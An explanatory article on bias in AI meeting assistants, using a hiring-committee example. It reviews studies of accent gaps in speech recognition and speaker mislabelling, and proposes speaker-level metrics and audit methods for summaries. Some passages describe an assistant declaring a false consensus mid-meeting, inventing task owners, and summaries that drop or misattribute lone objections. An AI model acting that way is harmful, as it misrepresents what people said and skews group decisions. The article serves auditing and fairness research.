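# Bias in AI meeting assistants: how to find it, and whether audits and user feedback make group decisions fairer

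## Deciding what counts as an unfair meeting outcome

An AI meeting assistant is software that uses speech recognition and a language model to transcribe a meeting, summarise it or take part in it. The usual kind, the "AI notetaker", joins a video call as an extra attendee or runs inside the calling software. It delivers a summary and a to-do list seconds after the call ends. Otter, Fireflies and Read.ai sell notetakers that join calls on other companies' platforms, while Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet have built-in transcription. Some assistants also contribute during the discussion, for instance by posting a running summary or inviting a quiet member to speak.

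Groups use these tools in meetings that decide who gets hired, which projects get money and who has to do what by when. An assistant can therefore affect the meeting outcome, which here includes what the group decides, what the record contains, and who gets credit, tasks or consequences as a result. Whether the effect is unfair depends on the definition of unfairness, and the available definitions conflict.

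Estimates of how many people attend meetings with a notetaker present vary widely. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, carried a July 2026 survey of 500 employed US adults, commissioned by a law firm, in which 33.4% had had a notetaker in their meetings and another 22.4% did not know whether anything had recorded them. Of the 167 who knew of a notetaker, only 34.7% said they were always asked for permission. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) cites a much higher figure, three in four professionals, from a 2025 survey of IT and business leaders by Fellow.ai, which sells a notetaker. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary employees. Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports for Gallup that 52% of US workers used AI of any kind in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026.

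For the Associated Press article *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, Bussewitz (2026) interviewed lawyers, privacy specialists and a human-resources executive. They worried mostly about where the recordings go, how long vendors keep them, and whether a bot on the call destroys the confidentiality of a conversation with a lawyer. In the survey behind Tech.co's *Nearly a Third of Workers Have Skipped Meetings With AI*, 48% of employees named inaccuracy or lost nuance as a drawback, slightly more than named privacy. Inaccuracy becomes unfair when it affects some participants more than others.

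### The stages of a meeting assistant

Suppose a company's five-person hiring committee meets to choose between two finalists for a post. Colin chairs, and Ruth, Hal and Bea sit with him in a conference room. Danuta joins by video from another city and speaks English with a Polish accent. The four in the room favour the same finalist. Only Danuta has phoned his former manager, who told her that he left two projects unfinished. She says, "I can't support him until we have talked to the second referee."

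The assistant starts from audio. The people in the room share a good microphone, while Danuta joins by laptop over a compressed connection. If the line drops for two seconds, no later stage can recover what she said. Compression may also degrade some voices more than others. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, cites evidence that telephone codecs degrade women's speech more than men's.

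Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript. It makes more errors on some accents than on others, and here losing a single consonant is enough to turn "can't support him" into "can support him". Lawyers have noticed the same risk. The Star's *All those AI notetakers?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, gives the example of "does matter" being transcribed as "doesn't matter".

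The software next labels the speakers, a step called diarisation, by splitting the recording by voice and matching each stretch to a person. Bussewitz explains that many notetakers compute a voiceprint, an acoustic profile of each voice, and tag the stretches "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". The method relies on assumptions about how long people pause and how they take turns. According to Lin and colleagues, software can treat a person who pauses mid-sentence as having finished, and can merge or drop people who talk over one another. Their example is someone who pauses for cognitive reasons, but a second-language speaker searching for a word may well have the same problem. The transcript could then attribute the end of Danuta's sentence, the part about the second referee, to Ruth.

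The summary and the action items come from a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The software gives the model the transcript and an instruction such as "summarise the key points". The model writes the summary one fragment at a time, basing each on the transcript, the instruction and what it has already written. This procedure does not require the model to go through the speakers one at a time. Some systems divide the work. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a classifier picks out the utterances that look like key points or action items, and a separate writing model turns each one, with the talk around it, into a sentence or two. If the classifier misses Danuta's objection, the writing model receives it only if it is next to an utterance that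 the classifier picked.

What a model treats as important therefore matters a great deal. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models on four kinds of text, including 90 meeting transcripts of about 11,000 words each. The experimenters asked for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and tracked which questions about the source a reader could still answer at each length. A model's ranking of topics hardly changed from run to run (correlations of 0.96 or more). It matched human ratings of importance only weakly, at 0.24 on average, and the match was also weak for meetings, where the five human raters agreed with each other fairly well (0.60). The models' direct ratings of topics were a poor guide to what their summaries kept (a correlation of 0.33). The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the raters judged only ten questions about meetings,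 so the exact figures will have changed. The stability is worrying for Danuta because, if a model ranks lone objections low, the omission of hers will not even out over the next ten meetings.

An assistant that takes part in a meeting can do harm before it writes a summary. Forty minutes in, it might post that the group agrees on the first finalist and offer to draft the letter, while Danuta is still trying to get back into the conversation over a video link. Only Danuta knows about her telephone call, which is the kind of situation psychologists reproduce in hidden profile tasks. The assistant's message closes the discussion before the others have weighed the call.

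Suppose Bea left early and relies on the summary when the committee votes. Danuta then loses a vote to someone who never heard her reason. This is plausible, as 29% of the employees in Tech.co's survey had skipped a meeting assuming that AI would fill the gaps.

People may also consult the record long after the meeting. Six months later, the new hire has abandoned a project, and a manager who opens the file to see who backed him finds five supporters, including Danuta. PYMNTS reports that plaintiffs' lawyers in employment lawsuits now routinely request meeting recordings, transcripts and summaries. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* (2026) adds that transcription errors are hard to spot or correct years later, once the participants' memories have faded.

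### Inclusion, misrepresentation and the swap test

Any of these mishaps could happen to Danuta once by accident, so calling the assistant biased requires a pattern over many meetings. Inclusion bias is a systematic difference in whose contributions appear in a summary. For example, a firm's summaries might omit points from remote members more often than equally important points from people in the room. Misrepresentation bias is a systematic difference in whose contributions a summary distorts, invents or credits to someone else. The firm's summaries might include remote members' points but credit them to a colleague more often than they do for people in the room.

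*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) drew this distinction for people mentioned in news articles. It used "hallucination bias" for a narrower problem, in which the people a model invents belong disproportionately to one group. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) applied both ideas to speakers in the European Parliament.

Steen and Markert score inclusion bias using odds. If summaries mention 80% of the speakers in the room and 60% of the remote speakers, the odds of a mention are 4 (0.8/0.2) for those in the room and 1.5 (0.6/0.4) for those who are remote. The score is the larger figure divided by the smaller, minus 1, so an unbiased summariser scores 0 and this one scores about 1.67.

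Group fairness requires a measure such as accuracy or inclusion to be equal across groups. Cunningham and colleagues ask for equal accuracy whatever a speaker's party, language or place in the speaking order. An assistant that attaches the right name to 95% of remarks by native speakers and 95% of remarks by non-native speakers meets the requirement on that measure for those two groups. It may still misname a particular speaker in a meeting that matters to her, because a group's average accuracy doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for each member.

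Comparing raw rates between groups can also badly mislead. Steen and Markert showed this with toy summarisers on a collection of news articles in which 62% of the gendered words were male. A program that picked three sentences at random scored 0.15 for bias when measured against an even split of male and female words, but 0.02 against the mix in the articles. They also built a deliberately sexist program, which favoured male words in sports stories and female words in family stories. It scored 0.02 against the even split, so it looked far fairer than the random program. Adjusting for the mix in the articles did not fully fix the measure, because the sexist program then scored 0.10, still better than the 0.14 for a program that merely preferred sports stories.

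Steen and Markert used a swap test, in which the checker runs the same text twice with only a personal attribute changed, such as gender, and compares the outputs. They changed first names, pronouns and titles in news articles. Given a version that named an executive Melissa Levin, one model made up the claim that she was the company's first female executive. For the hiring committee, a checker could rename Danuta "Daniel" throughout the transcript, change the pronouns to match, and see whether the objection fares any better. The checker would need to run each version several times, because a difference between two single summaries may be noise. In the salience experiments, repeated runs of one model on the same meeting agreed only to about 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect, about which individual facts to keep.

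Danuta's case is deliberately difficult because she differs from her colleagues in her connection, her accent and her opinion all at once. Swapping her words with Hal's shows whether the summary neglects the person or the view. If the objection disappears whoever voices it, the summary is neglecting a minority view, meaning an opinion that few participants hold, whatever their demographic group. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that 18 models tended to under-represent such views when summarizing public consultations. Testing the effect of accent requires new audio, because a transcript doesn't capture it.

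### Fairness standards that conflict

Even a checker with perfect measurements has to decide how much of the summary each person should get. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) describe two common answers. Equal representation gives each group the same amount of space, and proportional representation gives each group the share it had in the original. A third option is to divide the space by importance. Suppose the committee talked for an hour and the summary is 200 words long. The last column below reflects one possible judgement, that Danuta's telephone call was the most important thing anyone raised.

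| Member | Minutes of speech | Words, equal space | Words, by amount said | Words, by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | 24 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Ruth | 15 | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| Hal | 12 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Bea | 6 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Danuta | 3 | 40 | 10 | 80 |

Ten words are enough to report that Danuta had doubts about the favourite but not to explain why, and a doubt without a reason is easy to vote down. Allocating space by how much each person said also carries over any unfairness in the meeting itself. If Colin kept interrupting Danuta, she gets less space in the summary because she said less. Equal space corrects for that, but Steen and Markert point out that a summary that evens out an uneven source no longer represents it faithfully.

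Repetition also complicates the proportional rule. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) imagine a set of product reviews in which 67% are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while 33% are negative and spread evenly over four others. The proportional rule favours a summary that makes one of the positive points twice. They propose an alternative, Equal Coverage, which requires each review to have the same chance that some sentence in the summary covers its content. One sentence can then cover everyone who made the same point. Similarly, if Colin, Ruth, Hal and Bea on the committee all praised the favourite's test results and his manner, two sentences cover the four of them and leave plenty of room for Danuta's views.

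Importance is a difficult standard to apply because somebody must judge it. A corporate lawyer in The Star wanted minutes to have "the emphasis that the board would like", which is reasonable when the board faces a lawsuit but unfair to a director who disagreed. Asking readers does not settle the question either. Shandilya and colleagues showed six people summaries of tweets about the 2016 US election and the MeToo movement, with a known mix of authors in each. The readers could tell lopsided summaries from balanced ones, but they used different criteria depending on the topic. Their verdicts sometimes followed the balance between groups of authors and sometimes the balance of opinions. Six readers is a very small sample, but a larger panel would probably not be unanimous.

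When a meeting has to decide something, a sensible minimum is for the summary to include every distinct position on the decision, give its main reason, and attribute it correctly. Beyond that, the group can divide the space by whatever rule it prefers. People will still disagree about what counts as a distinct position, but a checker can test this minimum without first ranking everything by importance.

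### From the output to the consequences

The assistant affects Danuta through a series of steps. Its output becomes the record once someone files or circulates it. The record influences what members believe was said, those beliefs influence the decision, and the decision has consequences for the candidates and the committee. Most studies measure only one step, and a result at one step does not establish a result at the next.

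*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions in transcribing conversations from distant microphones, notes that a language model can correct or compensate for some mistakes in the words and speaker labels, so a faulty transcript may still yield a useful summary. If the transcript reads "I can support him until we have talked to the second referee", a model might restore Danuta's "can't" because the sentence makes little sense without it. A summary can also leave her out even when the transcript is flawless.

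People can also correct the record, though they don't always do so. Asthana and colleagues tried their system with seven Microsoft employees on their own meetings and let them add, edit and delete items. The participants wanted to use the recap as a shared document for reaching consensus. Sharing it would let Danuta correct it, but any error left uncorrected would reach many readers. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, examined 1,250 interviews about AI at work, using a language model for most of the coding. They describe AI notes distorting both participation in meetings and the record that colleagues later rely on. AI standing in for a worker's attention, in meetings or other tasks, came up in only 9.4% of the interviews. People let it happen in 65% of those cases and resisted it in 14.5%.

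Some of the evidence that summaries change decisions comes from outside meetings. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a University of California, San Diego study in which people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human one. But shoppers usually haven't heard the reviewers speak, whereas Colin, Ruth and Hal were in the meeting when Danuta objected and may remember her objection whatever the summary contains.

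Some invented numbers show how much an effect can shrink between the summary and the decision. Suppose the assistant drops a lone objection in 20 of 100 meetings. In 10 of those, someone votes based on the summary, and in 2 of those 10 the missing fact would have changed the result. Halving the omissions would then prevent one altered decision. But each of the 20 omissions leaves a faulty record, and Danuta's name can appear under a decision she opposed even where her objection would have changed nothing.

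## Checking the transcript for who is misheard or misnamed

A transcript can get Danuta's words wrong or attribute them to someone else. The standard measure of transcription quality counts only wrong words, so a checker also needs to measure how often the transcript names the wrong speaker.

### Word errors and speaker errors

Both measures need a reference transcript, which a person makes by listening carefully to the recording. A program lines up the software's version with the reference and counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word, or sometimes a whole invented phrase). Word error rate is the total divided by the length of the reference:

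word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Danuta's sentence, "I can't support him until we have talked to the second referee", has 12 words. If the software writes "can" for "can't", the word error rate is 1/12, or about 8%. The rate is the same if it writes "a second referee", which changes almost nothing. Even a high rate can be harmless. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) replaced perfect meeting transcripts with automatic ones that had a word error rate of 24%. Language models still did about as well at working out who was talking to whom, because many of the errors were dropped fillers and small stumbles. A checker should count errors in negations, names, numbers and dates separately, since those can reverse a decision.

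The speaker-aware measure is called concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, or cpWER. The program gathers all the words the software filed under each label and all the words each person actually said. Because the software may label people only as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", the program finds the pairing of labels with people that gives the fewest errors. It then adds up each person's errors and divides the total by the number of words in the reference.

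Suppose that in a 1,000-word meeting, A says 800 words and B says 200. The software recognises every word but attributes 40 of B's words to A.

| | A | B | Whole meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Words under that person's name | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Insertions | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Deletions | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Error rate after matching speakers | 5% | 20% | 8% |

Plain word error rate is 0, because all 1,000 words are in the transcript. cpWER is 8%, because each of the 40 words counts as a deletion for B and again as an insertion for A. Neither figure for the whole meeting shows that B lost a fifth of what she said. If the software had instead attributed 40 of A's words to B, cpWER would still be 8%, but A would have lost only 5% of his words and B's record would contain 40 words she never said. A checker should therefore report, for each person, how many of their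 words are missing and how many words in their record are someone else's.

Real systems can have the same word error rate but different cpWERs. In *M3-SLU*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran the same speech recogniser with two different speaker-labelling programs. On two-person conversations, the word error rate was 36% with both programs, but cpWER was 34% with one and 16% with the other. On recorded business meetings, the word error rate was 47% with both, and cpWER was 45% and 38%.

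cpWER can be lower than plain word error rate, even though words assigned to the wrong speaker only add errors to it. This is probably because overlapping speech has no single correct word order. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) point out in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* that plain word error rate can penalise a transcript for interleaving two people's words differently from the reference. cpWER mostly avoids this problem because it compares each person's words separately.

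### Recognition gaps between groups

The best-known figures on unequal recognition are now old. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026), the gap persisted when both groups said identical phrases, which pointed to how the systems processed sound rather than to vocabulary or grammar.

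Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on 16 people from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups. The average error was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Chicano speakers. The tests took place in 2022, so the results are older than the publication date suggests. The speakers only read single words in the frame "write ___ today". Some of them pronounce "pen" like "pin", and the frame gives the software no clue which word they meant, whereas the surrounding words in a meeting often would.

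In these tests, the choice of product mattered more than the speaker's group. Amazon's error rate ranged from 7% for white speakers to 13% for Chicano speakers, and every group had fewer errors with Amazon than white speakers had with any of the other three products. But Amazon's error rate for Chicano speakers was still nearly twice its rate for white speakers. A buyer who mainly wants fewer errors would therefore judge Amazon more favorably than one who wants equal accuracy across groups.

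Kolluri and colleagues tested the effect of shrinking a speech model to make it cheaper to run. They joined Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, to a small language model, removed layers from the part that processes sound, and measured errors on 26,417 recordings of people reading aloud. The full model's error rate was 13.7% for Asian speakers, 20.6% for white speakers and 27.2% for Black speakers. Removing two of the 32 layers lowered the average from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers to 28.1%. A company that checked only the average would have seen the smaller model as an improvement. Removing eight layers raised the rate to 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers.

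The 0.9-point rise is less certain than it looks because Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, and their significance test resampled recordings instead of speakers. A few unusual voices could therefore account for some of the rise, though the later widening is much too large to explain this way. The pattern did not hold on another collection, where speakers with Indian and South Asian accents started with an error rate of 15.8%, against 11.1% for US accents. There the average error rate got worse as soon as the first layers were removed, and the ratio between the two groups stayed at about 1.4.

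A bigger language model may not make transcripts much fairer. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Ginjala and colleagues compared nine models and found that fairness depended more on the part that processes sound than on the size of the language model. When a vendor announces an upgrade, a checker should ask which part has changed.

Recordings of real people differ in microphone, room and wording as well as accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, avoided this problem with what was in effect a swap test in sound. They used a speech synthesiser to produce the same 120 texts in 24 voices that varied in gender, age and accent, and asked two closed models a comprehension question about each text. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones, a gap of 5.7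 points. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live answered 94.6% and 89.8% correctly, a gap of 4.8 points. Indian and Spanish accents fell in between. The gaps between age groups were 3.2 and 2.5 points.

The five-point gap means that wrong answers nearly doubled, from 6.2% to 11.9% in OpenAI's case. The test measured understanding, not transcription, so it is most relevant to an assistant that listens and replies in the meeting. All the voices came from a single synthesiser, so part of the gap may reflect how that program imitates an accent. The test may also understate the gap. Shamsaie and Modarressi redid any clip that a recogniser got more than 5% wrong, so the synthetic accents may be easier to follow than real ones.

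The gender with the higher error rate varies across studies. Men had higher error rates in the English and Dutch recordings that Kolluri and colleagues used. Shamsaie and Modarressi cite older work in which automatic captions did worse for women, and Lin and colleagues' evidence also suggested that women lose more from telephone compression. A checker who expects more errors for one gender may miss a gap that affects the other.

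People adapt when software keeps mishearing them. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented US dialects who regularly used voice technology. When it failed, 83% repeated themselves and 50% stopped using it. At the three sites where the survey offered slowing down as an answer, 71% chose it. One participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. The sample came from advertisements, community centres and word of mouth, so the percentages may not hold more widely.

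These tactics work badly in a meeting. Danuta is unlikely to be watching the transcript while she argues, so she doesn't know that she needs to repeat herself. Slowing down uses up speaking time, and software that relies on pauses may register one as the end of her turn. She also can't easily stop using a tool that her chair has switched on.

### Keeping one identity per person

A firm that searches its old meetings for what Danuta said about a project needs the software to recognise her voice from one meeting to the next. Ordinary cpWER doesn't test this, because it matches speaker labels to people separately for each recording. In September 2026 Vispute and colleagues published a test that allows only one matching for the whole collection. If the software gives Danuta one label in March and another in April, only one of them can count as hers. The words under the other label count both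 as missing from her record and as insertions.

The experimenters used 129 recorded office meetings, about 13 hours in total, with 12 people who met in varying groups of three to seven. About 30% of the speech overlapped. Each system received the sound from a single device in the room and worked through the meetings in order, starting with no stored voiceprints. It had to match each voice to an earlier one or create a new identity. The experimenters then repeated the test with added noise, and again with recordings of dinner parties.

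ThyVoice had the lowest average error rate over the three conditions, 47.13%, against 54.75% for the runner-up, which used ElevenLabs transcription. The same team built ThyVoice, so this result deserves some caution. ThyVoice's overall lead came from the dinner parties. On the office meetings, an open research system called SE-DiCoW had a lower error rate, both on the original recordings (32.2% against 34.9%) and with added noise. Both ThyVoice and SE-DiCoW contain components trained on recordings related to these meetings, an advantage the commercial products may not have had. The team also did not test the commercial services exactly as customers buy them, because it attached the same outside voiceprint service to all five.

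The finding that the ranking changed is more convincing than the finding about which system won. When the team scored each recording separately, the ElevenLabs system beat ThyVoice in every condition, with an average error of 40.5% against 46.9%. On the dinner party recordings, the ElevenLabs system's error rose from 44% to 74% when it had to keep identities constant across recordings. Some systems split one person into many identities. The one based on OpenAI's transcription created 71 identities for the 12 people in the office meetings, and 124 when noise was added. A manager searching such an archive for Danuta's objections could find only a few of them and assume there were no others.

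An assistant built into the calling software may receive each connection's audio separately. Danuta would then be the easiest person to label, and the naming errors would affect the four people who share a microphone. A checker should find out how the product receives audio before guessing who is at risk of being misnamed.

### Overlap, addressees and the next speaker

Tests on a single speaker leave out much of what makes meetings hard to transcribe, such as people talking over one another. The amount of overlap varies widely between collections of recordings. Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues (2026), in *BEARING*, report that two or more people speak at once for 14.6% of speech time in AMI, a widely used set of recorded meetings, and 3.7% in VoxConverse, a collection drawn from videos. A vendor's accuracy figure from recordings with little overlap is therefore a poor guide to how well the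 tool will transcribe a heated committee meeting.

Vispute and colleagues tried several ways of handling overlap on 20 of their meetings. Separating the voices gave a cpWER of 34%, while discarding the overlapping stretches gave 55%. Overlap can also spoil later labels. When the software built voiceprints from audio of two people talking at once, the error with constant identities was 68%, compared with 41% when it used only clean stretches. Someone who is often interrupted has fewer clean stretches, so her voiceprint may well be worse.

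An assistant can also misidentify who is being spoken to. When Colin says, "Can you ring the second referee before Thursday?", the assistant has to record whom he asked. Lobandi and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 9,498 utterances from meetings and from conversations recorded through smart glasses. They used several microphones to measure the direction of each voice and marked it on the video, which raised a model's accuracy at naming the speaker from 54% to 74%. Accuracy at naming the addressee rose by only about two points and stayed near 50% to 60% for every method they tried.

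It is harder to tell whether a remark is addressed to one person or the whole group than to identify which person is being addressed. In the AMI meetings, when a remark was known to be addressed to one person, a simple rule identified that person 79% of the time. Using wording, turn-taking and gaze to distinguish remarks to one person from remarks to the group was right only 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Speakers looked at the person they were addressing in only 45% of remarks made to one person.

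People also find this difficult. Fukuda and colleagues had 12 people watch two AMI meetings and name the addressee of each remark. The participants were right 67% of the time, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 61% of the time on the same meetings with correct transcripts and speaker names. The participants were not native speakers of English, and native speakers might have done better. But the trained annotators who produced the AMI labels agreed only moderately. Some remarks probably have no clear addressee, so an assistant that always names an owner for a task will sometimes invent one.

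An assistant that joins in needs to predict who will speak next, since a bad guess means cutting somebody off. Language models did this well. Given only the text and the speakers' names, the open model Qwen3-14B scored 51 on a measure where random guessing scores 25, and it outscored the human judges on the two meetings they assessed. For that comparison, the model had a written record of at most about five minutes of the preceding conversation, whereas the judges relied on memory. In one example, the model chose A and B over participant C after generating the comment that C "hasn't spoken much lately". That may be a sensible prediction, but an assistant that used it to decide whose turn came next would keep giving turns to the people who were already talking.

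A speaking assistant must also work out whether anyone is talking to it. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Duplex-MPE*, played 2,000 synthetic group conversations, each in two versions, to eight open-weight speech systems, which anyone can download. The best, MiniCPM-o 4.5, began a reply to about 95% of the requests that named the assistant and kept quiet 93% of the time when it should have. Its replies were right only 45% of the time. If a person settled the question while it was talking, it stopped in time in 56% of cases. Another system, PersonaPlex, kept quiet only 4% of the time when it should have.

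Ma and colleagues also gave written transcripts of the conversations to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It responded to 95% of requests that named the assistant but only 30% of those that relied on context. An assistant like this would give less help to members who ask indirectly. The eight speech systems showed no clear difference between the two kinds of request, perhaps because they did not recognize the name as a cue.

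### Measuring the gaps in a firm's own meetings

The studies of accent and dialect mostly used recordings of one person reading aloud, which can't show whether an assistant credits words to the wrong speaker. The meeting studies had several speakers, but Vispute and colleagues report errors by system and recording condition, and Kwon and colleagues by system and collection. Neither breaks errors down by the speakers' accent, race or gender, and twelve speakers would be too few for that comparison anyway. These studies therefore don't measure how much more often an assistant misnames one demographic group than another in meetings. There is reason to suspect a difference, because Shamsaie and Modarressi cite an earlier audit that found demographic skews in speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person and is much like matching voiceprints.

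A firm can measure the difference itself. With the members' consent, a checker takes stretches from a few dozen meetings, favouring stretches in which the group decided something, and has someone who knows the accents write out who said what. The checker then compares this with the assistant's transcript and works out, for each person, the share of words lost, the share wrongly credited to them from others, and the errors in negations, names and numbers. When comparing groups, it is best to average over people rather than words, because otherwise one talkative member can dominate a group's average.

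The comparison also has to allow for chance. Shamsaie and Modarressi shuffled whole voices between groups 10,000 times and counted how often the gap was as large as the real one. Shuffling single utterances would be wrong, because 500 remarks from one person are still evidence about one person. This limits what anyone can conclude about a small team. If a team has three remote members and three office members, there are only 20 ways to assign them to the two groups. Even if all three remote members had more errors than everyone in the office, a random grouping would match that result one time in 20.

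Pooling data from several teams helps, and so do scripted recordings. Danuta and Hal could each read the sentence about the second referee several times, from her laptop and from the conference room. If the transcript still has errors when Danuta reads in the conference room, her voice is the more likely cause. If it starts missing Hal's words when he reads from the laptop, the connection is more likely.

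## Checking the summary for missing views

The usual measures of summary quality are bad at detecting that Danuta's objection is missing, because they treat the meeting as one block of text, regardless of who said what.

### Scoring each speaker separately

Researchers commonly score summaries with ROUGE-2 or BERTScore. ROUGE-2 counts how many of the source's pairs of neighbouring words also appear in the summary. BERTScore allows for synonyms by using a language model to convert each word into numbers that represent its meaning in context, then matching every word in one text to the closest word in the other. Higher scores are better on both measures.

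Cunningham and colleagues tried both measures on a toy debate about office spending before turning to the European Parliament. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks the proposal is a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The last column of the table shows the measure they designed to replace the other two.

| Summary of the debate | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
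|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

A summary that swaps two people's views, so that John opposes the doughnuts and Paul supports them, scores higher on both ordinary measures than a fair paraphrase. The paraphrase attributes the views correctly but scores lower because it uses different words. A vendor that chose its model by these scores could end up with one that copies phrases well but attributes them to the wrong people.

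For the score in the last column, a language model receives the finished summary and one speaker's name, but not the debate. From the summary, it writes down the issue that person raised, their position, their argument and any proposal. A program then uses BERTScore to compare this reconstruction with what the person actually said, and averages the results over all the speakers. If the summary omits Ringo, there is nothing to reconstruct and he scores 0. If it swaps John's and Paul's views, each man's reconstruction matches his own speech poorly.

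BERTScore also has two components, one for each kind of bias. Recall measures how much of the speech has a match in the reconstruction, so a group with low recall suffers from inclusion bias. Precision measures how much of the reconstruction has a match in the speech, and low precision points to misrepresentation.

The new score ranks the four summaries sensibly, but only 0.05 separates the fair paraphrase from the summary that omits Ringo. Averaging makes this problem worse in larger groups. With three speakers, omitting one lowers the average by a third, from 0.77 to 0.51. With ten speakers, the same omission would leave an average of 0.69, well above the fair paraphrase's score. A checker should therefore look at the lowest individual score, where the omission appears as a zero.

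Three people checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate and complete. Reconstructing with a different model gave similar scores, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.86. These checks support the reading step, but they don't show that BERTScore detects every reversal. Most similarity measures rate "can support him" as very close to "can't support him". For a committee of five, people can do the whole test by hand. A colleague who missed the meeting reads the summary and writes down what each member wanted and why, and someone compares the answers with the recording.

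### Speaking order in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues applied their measure to 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. They used old debates because the study needed each speech in English as well as in its original language, and the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models wrote the summaries: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, and two small open-weight models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model summarised both language versions of every debate using four methods, producing 2,000 summaries.

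To measure the effect of speaking order, they fitted a curve to the speakers' scores:

log(score / (1 − score)) = β0 + β1x + β2x²

Here x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. A negative β1 means scores fall as the debate goes on. A positive β2 bends the curve back up, so people in the middle can score lower than those at either end. For Claude Sonnet 4, the three coefficients were −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. For someone who spoke halfway through, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, which gives a score of 0.17.

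The same calculation gives the other scores in this table. "One step" means the model received the whole debate and an ordinary request for a summary. "Two-level" is a staged method described below.

| Model | One step: first, middle, last speaker | Two-level: first, middle, last speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
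| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, a speaker in the middle of the debate scored well under half as much as the opening speaker. The small models favoured the end of the debate and left out many middle speakers entirely.

The paper describes GPT-5 inconsistently. One passage reports a strong position effect for all five models, while another excludes GPT-5. The coefficients support something in between. GPT-5's β1 was −0.841, a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4's, and statistically significant only at the looser of the paper's two thresholds. Its β2 was not significant. So its scores fell gradually from 0.50 to 0.40 over a debate, with no sign of a dip in the middle. Someone checking an assistant built on GPT-5 might check the last agenda item most carefully.

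Some of the order effect may be legitimate. Parliamentary debates usually open with the people responsible for the proposal, who may deserve more space. The study did not shuffle the speeches to separate importance from position. But GPT-5 summarised the same debates without the dip, so importance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

A position effect can also become bias against a group. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites work by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect favoured whichever dialect came first. Meetings often have a similar order. If Colin always goes round the table before he turns to the video link, an assistant that favours early speakers will favour the people in the room, even without information about who is remote.

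### Summarising in stages

Cunningham and colleagues tried the simplest remedy by adding the instruction "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". It made no detectable difference to the order effect in any of the five models. With GPT-5, it also lowered scores overall, with fitted values falling from 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40 to 0.32, 0.28 and 0.24. Perhaps mentioning everyone left less room for each person's argument, though the study didn't test this.

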